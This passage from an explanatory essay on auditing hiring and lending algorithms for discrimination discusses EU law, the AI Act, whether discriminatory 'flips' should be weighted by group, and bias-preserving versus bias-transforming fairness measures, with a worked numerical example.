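EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably on a protected ground than another person "is, has been or would be" treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a comparison with an imaginary person, as in a swap test. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

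Employers can justify indirect discrimination more easily than direct discrimination, which has only narrow exceptions, so the cause of a gap matters a great deal. EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so courts must decide case by case whether a disadvantage is large enough.

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for companies that develop or use "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and lending. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, they can process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, which lets them compare groups when they would otherwise have no record of who belongs to which. The Act doesn't prescribe a parity gap, an impact ratio or a flip rate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until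 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. Discrimination law already applies to these uses.

### Should every flip count equally?

Laws that protect everyone equally don't settle whether every flip is equally bad. An auditor might count a flip against a woman as worse than one against a man, or accept some unequal treatment to equalise the groups' selection rates. Someone could accept either proposal without the other.

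The best argument for equal weights is that discrimination happens to individuals. If the care home rejects a man because of his name, he loses the same job a woman would have lost, and it doesn't help him that men do well elsewhere. Unequal weights also require somebody to rank the groups, and a ranking that is right on average can be wrong locally. In the care home, doubling the weight of flips against women would count harm to men, the excluded group, half as much as harm to women, the favoured one.

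Rozado describes a practical policy that many supporters of equal treatment could accept, which is to hide gender and ethnicity from the model but keep monitoring group outcomes. Removing only the explicit gender field may not be enough. When Rozado did this, the share of favourable decisions that went to women fell only from 56.4% to 54.1%, probably because the names remained.

The best argument for unequal weights is that the same decision can harm some people more than others. Kline, Rose and Walters found that large employers contacted applicants with Black names less often on average. A Black applicant who loses an interview because of their name is therefore more likely than a white applicant in the same position to lose another for the same reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more general principle, the "priority view", which holds that a benefit matters more the worse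 off the person who receives it is.

These arguments support some extra weight, but race or sex is only a rough guide to how badly off someone is. For example, a wealthy woman might have many other offers while a poor man has none. Weights based on each person's circumstances would fit the priority view better, but auditors seldom have that information and collecting it would be intrusive. The argument from repeated discrimination fits group weights better, provided the weight reflects evidence about the particular occupation.

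### Do equal rates justify unequal treatment?

The case for equalising rates starts from the concern that historical data may be biased. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU law aims at "substantive" equality, which means changing the conditions that hold some groups back as well as stopping present discrimination. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a system that reproduces the historical record perfectly will always pass it, and "bias transforming" if such a system can fail. Equalized odds is bias preserving. If managers underrated women in the past, a system that copies their judgements exactly will still pass. Demographic parity is bias transforming because the same system would fail it if those judgements left women with a lower rate of favourable decisions.

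Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 when the pandemic prevented exams. It predicted students' grades partly from their schools' past results. A strong student at a school with weak results could therefore receive a lower grade than they deserved, and this happened disproportionately to poorer students and those from ethnic minorities. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as designed, because its purpose was to match the historical pattern.

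A swap test would probably have missed this problem, since changing a student's ethnicity wouldn't change the school's record. Comparing group rates would have been more useful. The government replaced the predictions with teachers' assessments of individual students, which raised many grades without using ethnicity. So the example doesn't show that the remedy has to treat people differently by group.

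Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures and argue that anyone who uses a bias-preserving one may have to justify that choice legally. This is a good reason to measure group rates, but a weaker reason to require equal rates. A gap can reflect a legitimate difference in qualifications as well as inherited disadvantage, and the rates alone don't distinguish the two.

A further objection is that a developer can equalise rates by making one group worse off. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women. It can reach parity by approving only 40% of men, which doesn't help any women. Philosophers call this "levelling down". In a later paper, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell themselves criticise methods that achieve parity by reducing performance for the better-off group.

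A supporter of equal rates can reply that the lender should raise women's approval rate instead. That works for exam grades, and sometimes for loans, but not when the number of places is fixed. If an employer has ten jobs and gives one more of them to a woman, one fewer goes to a man. Supporters then have to defend the man's loss, perhaps by arguing that he would have got the job only because of advantages he didn't earn.

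The law limits this kind of correction. Title VII rules out separate cutoffs. EU law allows some "positive action", but the Court of Justice held in *Kalanke* (1995) that an employer couldn't automatically prefer women over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed a similar preference because the employer also considered each candidate's individual circumstances. An algorithm that always adds points to women's scores looks more like the preference rejected in *Kalanke* than the one allowed in *Marschall*.

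### Reporting direction and choosing a weight

People on both sides of this dispute can use the same two counts. Let a be the number of flips against women, b the number against men, and k the weight of a flip against a woman compared with one against a man. The weighted total is

k × a + b

Suppose an employer tests two tools on the same 1,000 pairs.

| | Against women (a) | Against men (b) | Total if k = 1 | Total if k = 2 |
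|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 60 | 30 | 90 | 150 |
| Second tool | 35 | 70 | 105 | 140 |

The first tool is better if all flips have equal weight, and the second is better if flips against women have double weight. If k is the weight of a flip against women relative to other flips, the totals are equal when 60k + 30 = 35k + 70, which gives k = 1.6. The employer only needs to know whether k should be above or below 1.6.

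Unweighted summaries can involve a moral choice too. The flip rate counts every flip equally. If auditors instead judge a tool by how close its net difference is to zero, they let a flip against a man make up for a flip against a woman, so a tool with 80 flips each way looks better than one with a single flip. That may be acceptable to someone who cares only about equal rates, but not to someone who thinks each flip wrongs an individual.

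An auditor who reports a and b separately doesn't have to decide whose loss matters more, but still has to decide which outcome is favourable and which changes are justified. An auditor who also publishes a weighted total should state the value of k and the reasons for it.
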